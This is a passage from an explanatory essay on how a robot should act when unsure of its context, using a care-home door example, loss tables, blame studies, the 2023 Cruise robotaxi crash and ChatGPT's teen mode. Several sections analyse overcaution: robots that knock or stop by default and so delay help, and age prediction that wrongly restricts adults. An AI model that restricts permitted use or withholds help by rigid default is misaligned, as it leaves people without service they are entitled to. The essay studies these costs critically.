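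Elkan warns that people easily measure different entries of a loss table from different starting points. For example, the table supplied with one public set of German credit data listed a bank's loss as 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one, and 0 for a correct decision. The two entries for refusing, 1 for a good customer and 0 for a bad one, should be equal, because refusing leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the customer would have repaid.

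The care-home table has the same form, because it gives the best action in each context a loss of zero. This doesn't affect the robot's choices, but it means that the sum of the losses doesn't measure how well residents are doing. When a resident collapses, the table gives entering a loss of zero, even though the collapse is bad for the resident however quickly the robot enters.

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) studies classifiers that may decline to answer. In Chow's model, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarizes, abstaining has a fixed loss, and the classifier should abstain when answering has a higher expected loss. For the robot, calling out from the doorway is similar to abstaining, although its loss varies with the context. If the room can only be a common room or a bedroom, the better of entering and knocking never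 has an expected loss above 1.82, so calling out, with a loss of at least 3, is never worthwhile. If the robot allows for a 5% chance of an emergency, the better of the two has an expected loss of 6.1, so calling out is worthwhile, with an expected loss of 4.15.

### A small chance of an emergency

With two contexts, knocking was the cautious choice and entering the dangerous one. An emergency reverses this, because waiting outside while somebody lies on the floor is the worst mistake in the table. To find where the robot should switch, keep the common room and the bedroom in their original proportion of 55 to 40 and let e be the probability of an emergency. The expected losses are

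Enter: 8.42 · (1 − e)

Knock and wait: 1.16 · (1 − e) + 100e

Call out: 3.84 · (1 − e) + 10e

Setting these equal in pairs gives two thresholds.

| Probability of an emergency | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 2.9% | Knock and wait |
| 2.9% to 31% | Call out from the doorway |
| Above 31% | Enter |

If the robot estimates 2% when the truth is 5%, it knocks when it should call out, and its expected loss is 6.1 instead of 4.15. If it estimates 5% when the truth is 2%, it calls out when it should knock, which adds only about 0.8 to the expected loss. Much larger errors can be harmless, since a robot that confuses 10% with 25%, or 40% with 80%, still chooses the right action. Calibration therefore matters most near the thresholds, and the one at 2.9% is in a range where data are scarce. Even if the true rate were 5%, in a home with records of 100 doors with somebody lying down, there would be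 about a one in eight chance that two or fewer were emergencies.

Standard learning methods can make this worse. Elkan notes that C4.5, a widely used program for learning decision trees, often reduces its tree to a single answer when all classes but one are rare. At the care home, such a tree would never report an emergency. Naive Bayes, another common classifier, tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. For such classifiers, Elkan suggests finding the best cut-off by trial on real cases instead of using the formula. Chow's rule is also no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes using a separate threshold for each class, which gave better results on remote-sensing images. Both remedies need recorded examples of the rare class, so a home with few recorded emergencies would struggle to use them.

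### Where the numbers come from

The simplest option is for the designer to set the weights, as the makers of the robot vacuum cleaner did when they gave an injury a weight of 40,000 and an interruption a weight of 5. A designer can supply numbers for every case, but has no special knowledge of how much a resident minds being interrupted.

Surveys could supply that knowledge. Malle and colleagues propose storing how strongly a community demands each norm as a value between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (prescribed), with 0.5 for optional actions. They would estimate it from how consistently people comply, how forcefully they insist and how severely they punish violations. People agree well on the order of such grades, but an order doesn't show whether one violation is twice or fifty times as bad as another. The scale is also bounded, so entering an occupied bedroom and leaving a collapsed person on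 the floor could both count as fully prohibited, although the example treats one as five times worse than the other.

A home could instead ask its residents and staff for the threshold and work out the losses from their answers. For example, it might ask how likely a room would have to be a bedroom before they wanted the robot to knock. Since the threshold is s / (s + l), an answer of 20% implies that an intrusion is 4 times as bad as a needless knock, and an answer of 5% implies 19 times. People may find this easier than assigning losses directly, but they are known to be unreliable with small probabilities, such as the emergency threshold.

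The robot might also learn its losses from corrections, since a sharp rebuke suggests a larger loss than a sigh. However, Malle and colleagues don't want robots to experiment on people, and they note that disapproval is rarer in communities where most people follow the norms. Disapproval in a care home would also be skewed, because a resident startled by the robot can complain at once and an unconscious one cannot. And a nurse who tells the robot that it should have knocked usually knows by then that the room was a bedroom, so the robot should not conclude that knocking was the better choice given what it knew at the door.

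The law provides few numbers for comparing how bad different mistakes are. The federal inspectors' guidance on visual privacy doesn't specify how many needless knocks would be as bad as one intrusion. Fines and damages put a number on what a mistake costs the owner or maker, but that may differ greatly from how much it harms the resident.

### Who bears each mistake

An intrusion harms the resident in the bedroom, and a delay harms the resident who has collapsed. Needless knocking mostly takes up the time of staff and people waiting for the robot, and a loud call can wake a bystander. The owner may face inspectors or a lawsuit, and the maker may lose customers. If the owner alone sets the losses, an unreported intrusion could get a loss close to zero.

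The robotics site Robohub asked readers about care robots whose patients request alcohol or unhealthy food against medical advice. Across 325 responses, who owned the robot significantly affected what people thought it should do.

For *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023) interviewed the people most affected, 30 residents aged 69 to 97 in nine Finnish care homes. The interviewer read each resident a story in which a robot nurse forces medication on an unwilling patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control, and some were so absorbed by this that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Those who needed the most care reacted a little less strongly and "supposed they would get used to anything".

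That last finding is a reason not to simply average residents' answers. The residents a robot would visit most often may report the smallest losses because they have already given up much of their privacy. In that case, a home that used their answers directly would protect them least.

About two thirds of the residents held the supervising doctor or the programmer responsible and insisted that the robot was not. Some said that a human nurse could at least explain the decision or ask the doctor about it.

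### Blame for acting and for failing to act

Public blame might seem a convenient measure of loss. Several experiments compare how people blame humans and robots for the same decision, most of them using variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by causing one person's death. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first such comparison, with 316 participants.

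Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, repeated it in Japan and the United States. In their first experiment, a repairman or repair robot in a coal mine could save four miners by diverting a runaway train onto a track where it would kill one. In the second, the agent could save the four by opening a chute, but one miner would fall through it and die. Participants learned whether the agent had acted, then rated its blame on a slider from "no blame at all" to "the most blame possible".

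| Experiment | Decision | Blame for the human | Blame for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the train (464 people in Japan) | Acted | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| | Did not act | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Opening the chute (1,134 people in Japan and the US) | Acted | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| | Did not act | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In both experiments, the robot that acted received more blame than the robot that did not, so the results don't show that a robot should act when in doubt. The difference was smaller for robots than for humans because people blamed robots more than they blamed humans for failing to act, but not for acting. The ratings exclude participants who said that a robot cannot be blamed or who blamed its designers. Among those who read about the robot in the second experiment, this excluded about 19% in Japan and 25% in the US.

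Blame for advice follows a similar pattern. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), a robot that advised against acting received an average blame rating of 5.26, compared with 3.39 for a human who gave the same advice. For advice to act, the ratings were 4.16 and 3.30, a difference too small to be conclusive.

Medical scenarios suggest the opposite. Laakasuo and colleagues gave 135 visitors to a Finnish library a version of their story in which the medication was helpful but not strictly necessary. When the nurse forced the patient to take it, people rated a robot's decision almost one point lower than a human's on a seven-point scale. When the nurse respected the refusal, they rated the two equally. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight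 experiments with 5,837 people. Participants approved less of an AI than of a human doctor when it withdrew life support from an unconscious patient, but not when it kept life support on.

One explanation is that these studies differ in which norm the robot breaks, and that whether it acts doesn't matter. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, warn that in trolley problems the agent follows the rule against killing by doing nothing, so it is unclear whether people object to the rule or to the inaction. They described a lifeguard who had to act either way, rescuing either an innocent fisherman or the two drunken motorboaters who had crashed into him. People judged a robot, but not a human, more negatively for saving the two culpable men. When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally culpable, people preferred the robot to save the larger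 number.

This suggests that people hold robots more strictly to whichever norm stands out in the story. At the half-open door, people would judge the robot harshly for intruding if the room turned out to be a bedroom, and for delaying if somebody had collapsed.

However, it is unclear whether people blame robots more or less than humans. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) found that people blamed robots somewhat less than humans in most conditions, and blamed them less when harm resulted than when it didn't. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed humans and machines equally for violating norms. Wording also affects the results. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, an asymmetry between good and bad outcomes reversed once the researchers removed descriptions of the agent's mental states and clarified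 the question.

Outcomes also distort blame. *Who is responsible?* (2025) points out that people who know how something ended can't ignore that knowledge, and they overestimate how predictable the ending was. In another of the Finnish nursing experiments, 267 people's ratings of the nurse's decision depended on whether the patient later died of unrelated causes. A robot has to choose before it knows the outcome, so it can't use such ratings as losses without correction.

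Blame and harm are different. A resident on the floor is no worse off if a robot left them there than if a nurse did. A robot that minimized expected blame would protect its owner and maker, and would protect residents only as far as the residents' interests matched theirs.

### When a robot is too careful

Research on alarms is the closest match for a robot that often knocks or calls out unnecessarily. Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few dangers as possible, so most of the alarms are false. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, operators then trust the alarms less and respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

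False alarms don't always reduce compliance or trust. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers comply less with collision warnings, and others in which compliance hardly changed. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people trusted a target-recognition aid with many false alarms as much as one with few, and telling them the false-alarm rate increased their trust.

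The hypothetical robot sees somebody lying down behind about 15 doors a day. If it called out at every one, it would disturb about 14 people a day who were fine. Residents might stop answering, and silence would then be weaker evidence that somebody had collapsed. The loss table omits this effect because it treats each door separately. A home could account for the effect by assigning a higher loss to calling out, but it would need to find out how quickly its residents stop responding.

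### Objections to numerical losses

One objection is that invented numbers give a false impression of precision. Nobody can show that delaying help is exactly 50 times as bad as a needless knock. The usual reply is to use ranges and check whether the choice changes within them. At the half-open door, with the other losses unchanged, calling out beats knocking if the loss for knocking in an emergency is above 61, and it beats entering if the loss for entering a bedroom is above about 10. A home that was confident both losses were above these thresholds would not need exact figures.

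But if the home could only place the emergency loss between 50 and 200, knocking would be best for some values in that range, and the home would need another rule to decide. It could choose the action with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. That rule favours calling out, with a worst-case expected loss of 4.15, compared with 11.1 for knocking. The choice would then depend on the top of the range, which may be the figure the home knows least about.

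A second problem is that a tiny probability of a huge loss can dominate every decision. Suppose a cautious designer raises the loss for knocking in an emergency from 100 to 1,000,000, because somebody might die, and raises the loss for calling out by the same factor, to 100,000. The robot should then enter whenever the probability of an emergency is above about 1 in 22,000, so it would walk in on almost every sleeping resident.

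Capping the losses prevents this, but the robot then treats all losses above the cap as equal. If the cap were 100, leaving one person on the floor would count the same as leaving thirty people in a smoke-filled lounge. The home could instead have the robot ignore any context whose probability is below a threshold, for example 1 in 10,000. A robot that passes 100 doors a day would still meet a context just below that threshold about once every 100 days, and would be unprepared for it each time.

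The third objection is that some wrongs should never be traded against convenience. In the loss table, ten needless knocks are as bad as one intrusion, so saving enough staff time could justify walking in on somebody who is undressed. Ranking the norms would rule this out if the robot first minimized harm to privacy and safety and considered convenience only to break ties. If all the losses in the common-room column count as convenience, the expected losses at the half-open door become 8 for entering, 5 for knocking and 2.5 for calling out, so the robot still calls out.

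When an emergency is out of the question, the ranking lowers the threshold for knocking from 9.1% to zero, so the robot has to knock at every common room that has any chance of being a bedroom. Somebody must also decide what counts as mere convenience, because a robot that stops at every door will be late with the medicine, and the delay may affect the safety of the resident waiting for it.

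## Falling back on cautious behaviour

The belief-weighted rule depends on accurate probabilities and losses. A robot on its first day in a new home may estimate both poorly, and if its list of contexts omits the kind of room it is in, it assigns probabilities only to the wrong contexts. Designers can prepare for this with a cautious default, a behaviour they fix in advance for use when the context is too uncertain. A fixed behaviour is also easier to test than a calculation whose result can change with every camera image.

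But "cautious" can mean at least four things, and they don't all lead to the same action at the half-open door.

### Four kinds of caution at one door

The robot could obey the strictest prohibition of any plausible context. The three norm sets contain only one ban, on entering a bedroom before somebody answers, so the robot treats the room as a bedroom and knocks. It never intrudes on anyone, but if the person has collapsed, it waits outside, which has a loss of 100, the largest in the table.

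Alternatively, the robot could take only actions that are permitted in every context it might be in. The common room permits entering, knocking and waiting, the bedroom permits only knocking and waiting, and the emergency permits only entering. No action is permitted in all three contexts, so the robot would have no acceptable action.

A probability cut-off solves this by letting the robot ignore unlikely contexts. A cut-off of 10% excludes the emergency, which has a probability of 5%, and leaves knocking as the only action. The robot then knocks on the assumption that nobody has collapsed. Raising the cut-off makes the robot less cautious. Above 40%, only the common room remains and the robot may enter. The result also depends on how the designer divides up the contexts. With a cut-off of 4%, the emergency still counts and no action is left. But if the designer lists collapses in bedrooms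 and collapses in common rooms separately, at 2.5% each, both fall below the cut-off and the robot knocks.

A third kind of caution is to choose the action whose worst loss is smallest. The worst loss is 20 for entering, 100 for knocking and 10 for calling out, so the robot calls out. The belief-weighted rule gives the same answer here, but the worst-case rule does not use the probabilities. Suppose the chance of an emergency fell from 5% to 0.1%, while the ratio of the common-room probability to the bedroom probability stayed the same. Knocking would then have an expected loss of 1.26 and calling out 3.85. The robot would knock under the belief-weighted rule, but under the worst-case rule it would still call out at every door.

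The worst-case rule is also sensitive to far-fetched contexts. Suppose the designer adds a context in which a doctor is stitching a wound, where calling out has a loss of 30 and entering has a loss of 20. Calling out now has a worst loss of 30, so the robot enters instead. It would do this whenever it saw someone lying down behind a half-open door, even if the chance of finding a doctor at work were one in a million.

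Finally, the robot could stop and do nothing. It wouldn't intrude on anyone, but if somebody has collapsed, it does at least as badly as a robot that knocks, so its loss in an emergency is at least 100. With a 5% chance of an emergency, its expected loss is at least 5, which is more than the 4.15 for calling out.

| Meaning of "cautious" | Action at the door | Worst loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
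| Obey the strictest prohibition | Knock and wait | 100 | 6.1 |
| Do only what every context permits | None available | – | – |
| The same, ignoring contexts below 10% | Knock and wait | 100 | 6.1 |
| Minimize the worst loss | Call out | 10 | 4.15 |
| Stop and do nothing | Stay in the corridor | At least 100 | At least 5 |

A designer can combine the worst-case and belief-weighted rules, for example by minimizing the worst loss among contexts with a probability of at least 1%. The robot would then call out when the chance of an emergency was 5% and knock when it was 0.1%, as it would under the belief-weighted rule. Between 1% and 2.9%, it would still call out, even though knocking has the lower expected loss.

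### Why prohibitions add up and duties don't

Suppose a robot can't tell whether it is outside a bedroom, where entering is forbidden, or in a library, where shouting is forbidden. It can simply do neither. In general, if one context forbids the actions in a set F₁ and another forbids those in F₂, the robot can obey both by avoiding everything in

F₁ ∪ F₂

which is the set of actions that at least one of the contexts forbids. This works as long as some available action lies outside the combined set. There usually is one, because a robot that stays still breaks few prohibitions.

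Combining the prohibitions of many contexts makes a robot more restricted, but combining their duties can leave it with an impossible task. If one context requires the robot to wait outside a room and another requires it to go in, it can't do both at the same time.

A duty can be rewritten as a prohibition, so the difference between them isn't purely logical. For example, the duty to enter at once in an emergency could become a ban on delaying help. The emergency norms would then forbid knocking and calling out, the bedroom norms would forbid entering, and a robot following both sets would have no permitted action. Ordinary prohibitions can be combined because a robot can satisfy them all by doing nothing. A strict default therefore works only if inaction is acceptable in every plausible context.

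In the photograph experiments described earlier, prohibitions were less specific to a scene than prescriptions. Because prohibitions from different contexts overlap, following all of them restricts a robot less than one might expect from the number of contexts. But a default made only of prohibitions leaves out everything the robot is required to do.

### When the default should take over

A designer also has to decide what counts as "too uncertain". An obvious trigger is the probability of the most likely context. For example, the robot might use its default whenever no context reaches 80%. At the half-open door, the most likely context has a probability of only 55%, so the robot would use its default.

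This trigger can miss cases that need caution because it depends only on the largest probability, and the danger can come from a small one. If the robot assigned 94% probability to a bedroom and 6% to an emergency, it would pass the 80% test and knock, with an expected loss of 6. Calling out would have a lower expected loss of 5.3.

Falling back whenever the context is uncertain can also make the robot cautious for no reason. Suppose the room is equally likely to be a common room or the scene of an emergency, and can't be a bedroom. The robot is as unsure as it can be between two contexts, but entering is the best action in both. Calling out by default would have an expected loss of 6.5, and entering would have none. A better trigger would depend on whether the plausible contexts call for different actions, and how bad it would be to choose the wrong action.

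That test needs losses and at least rough probabilities, so a default can't fully replace the belief-weighted rule. A default is most useful when the robot has reason to distrust its belief, such as when a scene looks unlike everything in its training data. But if the default varies with the context, the robot can still choose the wrong one, as happened in a serious accident in 2023.

### A robotaxi that pulled over

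On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to the US road safety regulator, the software was designed to limit risk and disruption after a collision. It would often pull the car out of traffic but sometimes keep it where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. On 2 October, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over when it should have stayed still.

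Cruise (2024) later published an investigation it had commissioned, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software estimated the location of the impact from the positions of nearby objects just before it. The woman was lying on the road in front of the car, mostly hidden from the laser sensors, with only a raised leg in view, and the software placed her at the car's side. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but its response to a side collision was to stop in the outermost lane.

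The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should not have moved it. But its map misplaced the edge of the lane, and the software calculated that it had further to go. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the taxi moved off and reached 7.7 miles per hour before slipping wheels triggered a separate fault response that stopped it.

The software did have a strict default for doubt about what the taxi had hit. After a collision, it treated every object that was not a vehicle or otherwise large as a pedestrian. Its tracking of the woman had become intermittent before the impact, but because of this default, Exponent concluded that the failure to classify her consistently did not contribute to the taxi's second movement. A default protects against only the kinds of doubt its designers had in mind, and this one did not help with the location of the impact,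 where the software acted on a single, wrong answer.

Both accounts come from Cruise or its consultants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, advises readers to assume that the investigation is as favourable to the company as possible. But the admission that the taxi chose the wrong response is probably reliable, because it is against Cruise's interest. Exponent also found that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

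Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could not have relied on ordinary driving to reveal the fault. The company recalled the software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that it said would have kept the taxi where it was.

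### What "minimal risk" means

Pulling over was meant to bring the taxi to a minimal risk condition, which a widely used engineering standard for driving automation defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that the standard isn't meant to cover safety. The term is at best relative, because the safest place for a car to stop when it can't continue its trip depends on its surroundings.

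Cruise's plans for technical faults show how a fallback can leave this out. The company ranked faults in five "degraded states", according to how well the car could still drive:

| State | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries on until the end of its shift |
| 2 | Finishes its trip if it can, then returns for repair |
| 3 | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Slows gradually while steering away from high-risk areas such as intersections |
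| 5 | Stops quickly in its lane |

Engineers can learn from the ranking what the car can still do, but not whether stopping in the lane would block an ambulance or whether somebody is lying beside the wheels.

Stopping can also be dangerous. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) told federal regulators that in most of the early incidents it had recorded, Cruise cars broke down in traffic lanes and human teams had to retrieve them. In a 2022 recall filing, Cruise described a car that stopped to avoid a predicted collision with a speeding vehicle, and called this a choice between two risks. A later recall dealt with cars that braked unexpectedly. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists the danger as a rear-end collision with someone following closely.

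Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly. This is conjecture, but such a response would be understandable. Stranded cars are a visible nuisance, while it is extremely rare for a person to be trapped under a car, so designers who respond to complaints will hear far more about stranded cars than about trapped people.

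Comparing the losses instead favours not moving. If moving with a person trapped underneath were 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, then by the threshold formula for two unequal mistakes, the car should stay put whenever the chance of a trapped person exceeded about 0.1%. The chance is surely higher than that after a collision with something that might be a pedestrian. Koopman recommends that a car not move after such a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone who might be underneath.

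Designers of self-driving cars can't use either staying still or pulling over as a cautious default that requires no knowledge of the context. Pulling over may be safer when a sensor breaks on a busy road, but staying still is safer when a person is under the car.

### A fallback with fewer norms

By contrast, the navigation system by Banisetty and colleagues, described earlier, drops its social objectives and uses ordinary navigation in places it doesn't recognize. The robot therefore follows fewer norms when it knows less about where it is.

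Banisetty and colleagues acknowledge that this default is likely to be worse than behaviour designed for the place, and they aim only for the robot to move safely from one point to another. That may be enough in an empty storeroom. But in an unfamiliar waiting room full of people, the robot could pass uncomfortably close to them or drive between people who are talking, which it would avoid doing in places it recognized.

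The system's existing objectives could easily have supplied a stricter fallback. Respect for personal space appears in all four of its social contexts, so the robot could keep that objective everywhere. It could also stay out of the space between a viewer and an artwork, and out of the space that a group shares, because it can follow all these prohibitions together. It would drop the duties to join the end of a queue and to take a place in a circle of people, because these make sense only in their own contexts.

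The stricter fallback can leave the robot without a path. In a crowded corridor, every route may pass through somebody's personal space, and a robot that treated this as forbidden would stand still and block the way. If the robot instead penalised routes for passing close to people, it could still get through while keeping as far from them as the corridor allowed. This compromise suits navigation around people because distance is a matter of degree, whereas a robot either enters a bedroom or doesn't.

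### ChatGPT's mode for teenagers

Stricter defaults for uncertain cases are already widely used outside robotics. OpenAI tries to give teenagers a more restricted version of its chatbot, ChatGPT, than it gives adults, but it often doesn't know a user's age. *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced that OpenAI was introducing a system to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The user's age is the uncertain context here, as the kind of room is for the care-home robot.

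The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式*, summarized how ChatGPT's age-detection system worked in October. It uses the topics the user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how and how often they use it, and the age of the account. It can treat someone as a teenager even if they entered an adult's date of birth. The restricted version limits violent, sexual and romantic role-play, as well as content that promotes extreme beauty ideals or unhealthy eating.

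OpenAI launched this version as ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings. OpenAI enrols every user it detects as under 18.

The estimate can change as the system gathers more evidence. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account can move from the adult version to the teen version. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie or an identity document, and OpenAI lifts the restrictions if Persona confirms they are 18 or older.

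Some adults resent having to share a selfie or a document to prove their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, many of whom minded the extra step less than being misclassified by a chatbot and having to hand over more personal information to correct it. The appeal therefore only partly reduces the harm of a wrong restriction, and adults who refuse to share this information stay restricted.

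The number of adults wrongly restricted depends on the system's error rates and on the share of users who are under 18. For example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, so one in three restricted users would be an adult, and it would miss 10 minors. If OpenAI lowered the threshold until the system caught 98% of the minors but wrongly flagged 15% of the adults, more than half of the restricted users would be adults.

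Appeals would give OpenAI a distorted picture of these errors, because they would tend to come from adults in the teen version. Teenagers in the adult version have a reason to keep quiet. If the company adjusted the system to reduce successful appeals, it would tend to restrict too few people. Complaints in the care home would be skewed in a similar way.

The stricter default is still easier to justify here than in the case of the half-open door. An adult who wrongly gets the teen version can usually wait a day for the adult one, and most of the restrictions are prohibitions, which ChatGPT can follow without knowing the user's age. But the teen version also includes a duty, and critics have found serious failures to fulfil it.

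Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports tests by an institute at the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media. OpenAI had promised to alert parents when a child might be in serious danger. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, talked about self-harm for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. No alert came after a 30-minute conversation that included a statement about planning suicide, or even after an hour of talking about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder.

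These conversations show that the alerts can fail, but not how often, and Fowler says that some of the other protections worked. They also don't test age prediction, because the accounts already belonged to supposed teenagers. But they do show the limits of a strict default. Choosing the teen version determines which topics ChatGPT should avoid, but to alert a parent at the right moment, it also has to detect an emergency within a conversation, which is another problem of identifying the context.

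### What too much caution costs

Fowler wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes these problems. For teenagers, this would be like a robot stopping and doing nothing. It would prevent harmful conversations with ChatGPT, but it would also take away the help some teenagers get from it, and they might turn to another chatbot with fewer protections. Mistakes about age would also be more serious, since an adult whom the system mistook for a teenager would lose access entirely until they proved their age.

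In the invented care home, we can count the mistakes each default would cause. The robot sees somebody lying down at about 15 doors a day. About eight of these lead to common rooms, six to bedrooms and 0.75 to emergencies.

| What the robot always does | Effect on residents |
|---|---|
| Enter | Intrudes in six bedrooms a day |
| Knock and wait | Delays help for about three people every four days |
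| Call out | Disturbs about 14 people a day who are fine, and briefly delays help in emergencies |

The robot that always knocks can be slow to help someone who has collapsed. A visitor would be unlikely to see this happen, and might think the robot the best behaved because it respects everyone's privacy. An inspector who measured only intrusions would give it a perfect score. To detect the harm caused by its caution, the home would have to record how long people waited for help after collapsing, including when the robot followed its rules exactly.

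People may also switch off a default that annoys them. Suppose the staff get tired of the robot's voice and sometimes disable calling out, so the robot just enters. Calling out has an expected loss of 4.15, compared with 8 for just entering. If the staff disabled calling out more than about half the time, the average loss would rise above 6.1, the expected loss for a robot that always knocks and whose knocking nobody disables. A designer who assumes that people will leave a default switched on may therefore choose one that is too intrusive.

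Making the default impossible to disable would prevent this, but some people have good reason to override it. A nurse who knows that a resident has collapsed needs to be able to send the robot straight in, and an adult needs a way out of a mode meant for teenagers. The Persona check lets adults lift the restrictions, but it takes time and requires them to give up some privacy. In the care home, the override would have to work within seconds, and the robot would need to verify that the person giving the order was a member of staff.

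The home could reduce these drawbacks by limiting how long a default lasts. If the robot knocked, waited ten seconds and then called out, it would respect the bedroom's norm at first without leaving a collapsed person unaided indefinitely. The best waiting time would depend on how quickly residents usually respond and how much harm each second of delay does. Someone who is getting dressed or is hard of hearing may need more than ten seconds to answer, though even ten seconds is a long delay for someone who can't breathe.

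## Looking again or asking a person before acting

A cautious default relies on what the robot already believes. The robot at the half-open door could instead try to learn more before acting, by moving to get a better view or asking someone. Both take time and may disturb people, so the robot has to judge whether the information is likely to be worth it.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much the expected loss falls if the robot learns something before it acts. If L(b) is the lowest expected loss the robot can achieve with belief b, the value of a question is

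L(b) − Σ P(o) · L(b′)

Here o is a possible answer, P(o) is the probability of getting it, and b′ is the belief the robot would have afterwards. The sum runs over all possible answers.

Given its present belief, the robot's best action is to call out, which has an expected loss of 4.15. If somebody told it the context, it would take the best action for that context, with a loss of zero. Knowing the context is therefore worth 4.15.

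That figure leaves out the time spent waiting for an answer. Suppose an answer takes ten seconds, and this delay adds a loss of 40 if the person has collapsed. With a 5% chance of an emergency, the wait adds an average loss of 0.05 × 40 = 2, which reduces the gain from asking to 2.15. Asking is then worthwhile only if interrupting somebody causes a loss of less than 2.15, which is close to the loss from one needless knock. If the delay added a loss of more than 83 in an emergency, the robot should call out at once without asking anyone.

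The robot may be able to ask only a yes-or-no question. The table compares three such questions by how much the robot learns from each, measured in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

| Question | Information | Action after "yes" | Action after "no" | Value before delay | Value after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an emergency? | 0.29 bits | Enter | Knock and wait | 3.05 | 1.05 |
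| Is this the common room, with nothing wrong? | 0.99 bits | Enter | Call out | 1.65 | −0.35 |
| Is this a bedroom, with nothing wrong? | 0.97 bits | Knock and wait | Enter | 4.15 | 2.15 |

The robot learns over three times as much by asking about the common room as by asking about an emergency, but the question about the emergency is worth almost twice as much. Without asking, the robot would call out, and either answer about the emergency changes that. If it asks about the common room and hears "no", it still calls out, because it can't tell a bedroom from an emergency. When the delay is included, asking about the common room is worse than not asking.

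The question about the bedroom is as useful as knowing the exact context. If the answer is "no", the robot still doesn't know whether it faces a common room or an emergency, but it should enter in either case.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example of a question that is informative but has no value for the decision. A travel assistant has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal a preference but wouldn't help the assistant choose a flight, so it should ask when the user has to arrive.

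The value of information is never negative if we ignore the time and effort of getting it. This result goes back to work by Ronald Howard in 1966. The robot's possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, average out to its present belief. It could always ignore the answer and do what it had planned, so being free to choose again can't make it worse off on average. But the result assumes that the robot interprets answers correctly. Huang and colleagues point out that an agent that misuses an answer can end up worse off even if asking takes no time or effort. They therefore measure a question's value by running the agent from the same point in a task, several times with the question and several times without it, and comparing the results.

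Measuring information in bits can still be a useful guide when losses are hard to specify. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded a small language model for asking questions whose answers made the user's true goal look more probable. When the model asked questions on behalf of five different customer-service agents, the agents' success rate rose by 3.7% on average, and each task took only 0.3 more steps.

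### KnowNo and the promise to be right often enough

Many robots now plan with language models, which can be confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method for deciding when such a robot should ask for help. KnowNo was the first system to apply conformal prediction to planning with language models. This statistical technique replaces a single answer with a set of answers large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate.

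In one of their kitchen tasks, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability. Comparing single letters avoids a bias that arises when the model scores sentences of different lengths.
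3. Beforehand, the researchers collected N example situations and marked the correct option in each. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly.
4. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate ε. The system sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
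5. In a new situation, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
6. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose among them.

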